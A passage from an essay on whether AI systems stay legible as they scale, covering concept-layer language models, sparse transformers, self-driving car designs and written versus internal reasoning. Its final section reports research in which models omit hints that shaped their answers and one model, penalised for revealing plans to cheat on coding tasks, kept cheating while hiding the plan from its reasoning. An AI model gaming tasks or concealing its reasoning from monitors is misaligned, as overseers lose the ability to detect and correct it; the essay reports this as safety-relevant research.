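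Guide Labs has released the model, and Morishige's *Can You See What's Inside?* describes running it on a desktop machine. That run only checks that the released model works. Replicating the scaling results would require training many models with and without the module, which no outside group appears to have done.

### Smaller language models with concept layers

Other language models with concept layers are smaller or have much shorter lists of concepts. Guide Labs lists among its team's earlier work a protein-design model that treats a protein as a sentence written in amino acids. The team trained versions with 24 million to 3 billion parameters and more than 700 named concepts, and reported that these versions predicted amino acids about as well as ordinary models. The concept layer was also open, because it had an unnamed channel beside the named concepts. Biology is also a favourable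 case, because researchers can calculate many useful properties of a protein directly from its sequence, without human judgement.

In 2025 researchers at the University of California, San Diego, added concept layers to existing language models. For one task the concepts were the four topics of a news collection: world, sport, business and technology. Four topics don't hold enough information to write an article, so the text-writing model also had an unnamed channel. The researchers trained the model against a small classifier that predicted the topic from that channel, which pushed topic information into the named units. This makes the topic easier to change by hand, but most of what the model writes still depends on the unnamed channel.

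Backpack language models, which Stanford researchers introduced in 2023, learn several lists of numbers for each word and have no list of concepts. The lists of numbers often correspond to different senses or uses of the word, and the model predicts the next word from a weighted sum of them. A Backpack with 170 million parameters matched the loss of an ordinary model with 124 million, so it needed about 37% more. The researchers didn't train versions large enough to show whether this overhead would persist at Steerling's size.

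### Restricting the form of a network

A 2022 experiment gave an early sign that a network can move information out of the parts people have made readable. Researchers at Anthropic replaced a standard function inside the network with the softmax linear unit, which multiplies each value in a list by a weight. The weights add up to 1, and the largest values get most of that total, so the list (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02). Small values almost disappear, which makes the network less likely to spread one feature thinly over many neurons. In most of the models they tested, the share of neurons people could interpret at a glance rose from about 35% to 60%.

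On its own, the change made the models perform worse. The researchers restored performance by adding a step that rescales each list to a standard size. But rescaling can also enlarge the small values that the new unit suppressed, and the researchers suspected that these values carried other features. The new design made some features easier to read but may have made others harder to find than in an ordinary network. Steerling's residual has a similar role, but its advantage is that people know where it is and can measure it.

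In 2025, OpenAI researchers tried a stricter restriction by training weight-sparse transformers, language models in which nearly all the weights are zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights, about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. Then, for each of 20 simple Python tasks, they removed every part of the model that the task didn't need.

One task was to close quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. In the parts that remained, one neuron detected that a quotation mark had appeared, and another distinguished single marks from double ones. A later step used the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. Across the tasks, the working parts were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same loss.

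People disputed the efficiency of these models in the online discussion of sparsity. They take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability, partly because graphics processors are good at multiplying full tables of numbers and gain little from scattered zeros. Larger sparse models gave a better combination of capability and readability. But the researchers could not keep them readable beyond some tens of millions of nonzero weights, so it is unknown how much extra computation a sparse model of Steerling's size would need.

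Sparsity restricts only a network's form, yet it reduces efficiency much more than Steerling's fixed list of 33,732 concepts, probably because a sparse network has no residual. Everything it computes has to pass through the few connections that remain, whereas Steerling can send anything its concepts miss around them. The sparse models are small, but they are better evidence of how much an enforced constraint can reduce efficiency.

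The OpenAI team has also started to train links that translate between the internal states of a sparse model and those of an ordinary one. If these links prove accurate, researchers could study a readable copy of one behaviour at a time, and the model people use would not have to be sparse.

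## Legible intermediate steps in systems in use

According to premise 4, developers will abandon a legible design once it limits performance. Self-driving cars are a good test because a company needs both a car that drives well and evidence that it is safe. Waymo, Tesla, Wayve and Mobileye have all moved towards learned systems while keeping some outputs that people can read, such as vehicles, lanes or a map of safe paths. But in at least three of these companies' systems, the car's decisions no longer have to pass through named objects.

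### From a chain of steps to one network

The older design for a self-driving car is a chain of three steps:

1. Perception turns camera, radar or laser data into a list of named things with positions and speeds, such as a cyclist 20 metres ahead moving at 5 metres a second.
2. Prediction estimates where each thing will go next. If a parked van is in the cyclist's way, the cyclist will probably swing out around it.
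3. Planning compares possible paths for the car and picks the one with the lowest total cost. Engineers often wrote these costs by hand, with a high cost for passing close to a cyclist and a lower one for braking hard.

If the planner receives only the list, the list is a closed layer, so a cyclist's glance over the shoulder can't affect the plan unless the list has an entry for it.

Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, described networks that predicted lanes, moving objects and "occupancy", meaning whether each small block of space around the car has something in it (Elluswamy (2023), in *[CVPR'23 WAD] Keynote*). Occupancy lets a car avoid an obstacle that nobody thought to name. But it is too crude for some scenes, since smoke occupies space and a car can still drive through it. Lanes caused a different problem, because people looking at the same road sometimes disagree about whether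 it has one lane or two.

An end-to-end network replaces the whole chain. It maps sensor data to steering and acceleration, and training adjusts everything in between. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy (2025) said that Tesla's cars no longer had an explicit perception step. The network has to turn about two billion tokens of input, covering 30 seconds of driving, into roughly two tokens of output.

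Elluswamy gave two main reasons for the change. The first is that people can't write down exactly what they want from a driver. In one of his videos, a Tesla moves into an empty oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, and it is hard to specify in code how bad a puddle is compared with driving on the wrong side. The second is that the interface between perception and planning loses information, including how uncertain the system is. Only the second reason counts against named concepts, because a learned planner could weigh "puddle" against "empty oncoming lane" if it received both.

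Wayve's co-founder had earlier objected more broadly that nobody can list the information a car needs for every rare situation (Kendall, 2019). He argued that ten years of work and billions of dollars had not been enough to do so even in Phoenix, Arizona. Waymo has since driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver. Its published design suggests that it found a way around the gaps in its list, rather than having a good enough list.

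### What the four companies keep

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes components that pass each other embeddings, learned representations with no preset meaning. Training can adjust every component to reduce errors in the final output. Alongside the embeddings, the system outputs descriptions of objects, their attributes and the road layout, so these descriptions form an open layer.

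Waymo uses the named outputs to check the car's plans, run simulations and give feedback in training, and the names make each job easier. A checker needs a pedestrian's position to reject a path that comes too close. Moving a few hundred simulated objects around a map takes much less computation than generating video for every camera. A program that grades driving needs the colour of the traffic light to penalise the car for running a red light.

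Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) gives a reason much like Sutton's for merging many specialised modules into a few large models: the data should determine what is relevant "rather than brittle human priors". But it also rejects a single black box. A separate validation layer tests every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. This layer uses AI too, so its firm rules still depend on the system correctly detecting what they refer to.

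Tesla uses named outputs for debugging. Elluswamy (2026), in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, argued against "artificial bottlenecks" between perception and planning, but said the same network can also output vehicles, traffic lights and road boundaries. If a car parks too close to its neighbour, engineers can use these outputs to check whether the network misjudged the shape of the space. He compared them to reasoning traces. That comparison overstates their role, because in the 2025 talk he said that the control actions are the only output that matters in the car. Since the named outputs and the control actions come from separate branches, the network could identify a pedestrian correctly and still fail to brake.

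Similarly, Wayve (2019) trained its network to label the parts of a scene and estimate depth and motion, as extra tasks to improve its internal representation. In July 2026 Shirouzu reported for Reuters that Wayve's system produces a "safety map" of the traffic and identifies safe paths through it. Wayve's Kendall said in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that it is naive to expect a complex intelligent machine to be strictly interpretable, and that combining handwritten rules with a learned system can give the worst of both. However, the technology chief of Nissan, a Wayve customer, told Reuters that although Wayve's system is the "most advanced", it is difficult to see how it makes decisions.

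Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, relies on names the most. Its *Compound AI* (2025) describes separate layers for perception, planning and control, which engineers can improve independently. The planner also learns in a simulator made of named road users on real road maps. According to Mobileye's *Prof. Amnon Shashua at CES 2026* (2026), the simulator produces billions of hours of driving overnight, so here the names let the system use more computation.

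| Company | Readable outputs | Main uses | Way around them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Objects, attributes, road layout | Checking plans, simulation, feedback in training | Embeddings connect the components |
| Tesla | Objects, traffic lights, road boundaries, occupied space | Debugging, extra training signal | Controls come straight from the network |
| Wayve | Safety map; scene labels, depth and motion in 2019 | Finding safe paths; extra training signal | One network from sensors to motion |
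| Mobileye | Road users, road structure, drivable paths, obstacles | Planning, simulation, checking | Engineers can add a subsystem that skips them |

Names also let separate systems check one another. Mobileye presents a scheme in which one system predicts where the lane is, a second checks whether that prediction is valid, and a third supplies a fallback if it isn't. If each fails once in 1,000 cases and the failures are independent, the combination fails about three times in a million. The scheme works only because all three systems' outputs refer to the same thing, a lane. Independence is doubtful, however, since glare from a low sun could cause all three to fail.

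### Named outputs as a training signal

Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz (2024), Mobileye's chief executive and chief technology officer, argue in *Autonomous decisions* that named categories such as road users and lanes help a driving system learn. They accept that these categories may not capture everything relevant, which adds a source of error, but argue that each part of the system needs far less data. For example, a tractor parked beside the road doesn't affect the car's path, so a network that learns only from steering and braking learns almost nothing from it. A network that must also label vehicles learns what a tractor looks like before it encounters one in its own lane.

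The second network can still be end-to-end, with one branch for the controls and another for the labels. Concept labels had the same benefit with the knee X-rays, where they let a model learn from a quarter of the data. In this network, though, the labels don't restrict what information reaches the controls.

Waymo has measured something similar in EMMA, a research model built on Google's Gemini. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* cites EMMA as evidence that the two companies' methods are more alike than their reputations suggest. EMMA maps camera images to planned paths, objects and road layout. Waymo found that training on all three tasks together improved all three. When the model also wrote out its reasoning first, including which objects mattered, its planned paths improved by up to 6.7%. These tests compared its plans with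 recorded drives, and Elluswamy warns that good results on recordings may not carry over to a car in traffic.

The same two executives, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), answer Sutton by name in *Driving The Long Tail*. They agree that scaling is necessary but calculate that it is too slow by itself. If error falls in proportion to the amount of data raised to the power −0.1, cutting the error rate from one in 100 to one in a million takes 10<sup>40</sup> times as much data. This figure depends heavily on the exponent, and would be 10<sup>8</sup> at −0.5. Nobody has shown that serious driving errors follow the same curve as average loss.

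Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz's 2024 example is easier to relate to a real fleet. Suppose a car fails once in a million hours because of 1,000 rare situations, each of which occurs once in a billion hours. To reach Mobileye's target of ten million hours between failures, engineers have to fix 900 of them. A million cars driving an hour a day would encounter about one of these situations a day, and Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz estimate that the work would take around three years. But encounters become rarer as engineers fix the situations, falling to one every ten days when only 100 are left, so the work would be expected to take about 2,300 days, or more than six years.

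Mobileye's remedy is an AI agent called Meteor that studies the driving network's failures and describes what they have in common, such as "motorcycle rider head-on to traffic". It finds or generates more examples, checks that the network fails on those too, and adds them to the training data. Nobody writes the list of situations in advance, and the driving network doesn't have to use Meteor's descriptions. But Meteor defines a reproducible failure as one it can name, so it could miss a pattern with no simple description.

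### Safety records and company claims

Waymo has the strongest published safety record of the four. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) reports more than 170 million miles without a human driver up to December 2025, with 82 to 92% fewer crashes than average human drivers in three severity categories. Elluswamy said in 2026 that driving with Tesla's system is twice as safe as driving a Tesla manually, based on over 10 billion miles. A human supervised most of those miles, so the two records don't measure the same thing.

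They don't isolate the effect of named outputs either, because Waymo's cars also have lidar (laser sensors that measure distance), radar and detailed maps, while Tesla relies on cameras. Waymo told Axios (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026) that it had tried pure end-to-end systems and they did not meet its safety standard at the scale it operates. This experience is relevant, but Waymo gave no figures, and Axios points out that stricter safety standards would favour the company with the longest record. Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, told Reuters that he wouldn't call either technology safer than the other.

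Companies also have reasons unrelated to driving performance for keeping named outputs. Passengers like to see on a screen what the car has noticed, engineers already have tools that work with objects and lanes, and a regulator may ask why a car braked. The fact that companies still keep these outputs is therefore good evidence that they are useful and practical to keep, but much weaker evidence that the driving depends on them.

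Researchers at MIT and Motional, another driving company, came closer to testing a concept layer on the road. They added named concepts to a learned planner in a real car, so that the person behind the wheel could see which concepts were influencing the planner. The explanations helped drivers predict what the car would do, but a driverless taxi has no supervising driver to benefit from them.

### Written reasoning in language models

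Some driving systems also produce written reasoning. Nvidia's Alpamayo 1, a model with 10 billion parameters, outputs it along with a path (AutoConnectedCar, 2026). However, Waymo finds models that combine images and language too slow for real-time control, and uses one for slower judgements, such as whether to turn around because a vehicle is on fire ahead. Elluswamy says that Tesla's model can reason in words when necessary, but that doing so for every decision would cause too much delay.

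A chatbot has time to write out intermediate steps before it answers. In 2022 Google researchers gave language models a few solved maths problems before asking a new one. When the examples contained only answers, their largest model solved about 18% of a set of school maths problems. When the examples also showed the working, the model wrote out its own working and solved 57%. Small models gained little or nothing, so this legible step helped more as models grew, which is the opposite of what premise 4 predicts.

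Developers then trained models to reason by trial and error. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, which it trained from an ordinary language model by rewarding correct answers and the use of a simple format. The training included no human examples of reasoning. The model's score on a difficult high-school maths competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and it learned to write longer solutions and recheck its work.

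The success of written reasoning fits the bitter lesson because a general method improved results by using more computation, both in training and for each answer. Nobody gave the model a list of mathematical concepts to use. But all this extra computation went through words that people could read, which challenges the argument against legibility. The result shows that intermediate steps in human language can raise capability, even in the strongest models of the time. It doesn't show that a fixed list of concepts would work as well, because written reasoning restricts only the form of the steps.

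The intermediate text matters because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can complete before producing a token. To build on the result of its last layer, it has to write something down and read it back. Suppose a model can do 50 such steps in one pass and a problem needs 200. At least some intermediate results must then go through the text, although the text need not describe them accurately.

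R1-Zero's reasoning was often hard to follow and mixed languages. For its next model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for staying in one language and measured a slight drop in performance from this legibility constraint. But the reward applied only to the choice of language, and reasoning written entirely in English may still not be the reason for the model's answer.

### Reasoning without words

Each token of text carries little information. Choosing one token out of 128,000 conveys at most 17 bits, whereas an internal state of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 65,536 bits. If a model could pass its internal state straight back to its first layer, it might reason in far fewer steps.

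Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta tested this in December 2024 with a method called Coconut. They trained versions of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to reason in words, to reason in internal states, or to answer without reasoning.

| How the model reasoned | School maths: correct | School maths: tokens | Logic puzzles: correct | Logic puzzles: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 16.5% | 2 | 76.7% | 8 |
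| In words | 42.9% | 25 | 77.5% | 49 |
| In internal states | 34.1% | 8 | 97.0% | 14 |

Reasoning in words worked better for maths, and reasoning in internal states worked better for puzzles that required searching through many connected statements. An internal state can keep several possible routes open, much as Harpy did when it recognised speech, while a written sentence usually follows only one. Coconut still depended on human language, because its training began with written solutions and gradually replaced the steps with internal states. Without this gradual replacement, the maths score fell to about 14%, no better than without reasoning.

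In 2025 Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained a larger, 3.5-billion-parameter model that could repeat a block of its layers as many times as needed before writing each token. More repetition improved its scores on reasoning tests, until it used about as much computation as a 50-billion-parameter model. The model didn't need examples of written reasoning to learn to do this. So unreadable reasoning can also turn extra computation into better answers. But these experiments were far too small to show that it would beat written reasoning in a leading model.

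Readable reasoning could also become less common without any new design, if ordinary models learn to do more of their reasoning before they write anything. Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra may be early signs of this.

Even when a model writes a lot, the text may leave out what decided the answer. In 2025 Anthropic researchers added hints to test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. A model could answer most of these questions without much working, so the result is weaker evidence about problems that are too long to solve in one pass.

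Developers have said they want to keep the reasoning readable. In July 2025 more than 40 researchers, including some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, called readable reasoning a fragile opportunity for safety and urged companies to consider how their training methods and model designs affect it. Companies could make the reasoning less informative by trying to improve it. Earlier that year, OpenAI researchers had penalised a model whenever its reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on programming tasks. The model kept cheating, but its reasoning often no longer revealed the plan.

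OpenAI researchers also estimated how much extra computation readable reasoning might require. In December 2025 they reported that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger model that reasons briefly, and that the smaller model's reasoning is easier to monitor. But the smaller model uses more computation in total to reach the same answer, which they called a "monitorability tax". A company would need this extra computation for every question its users ask.
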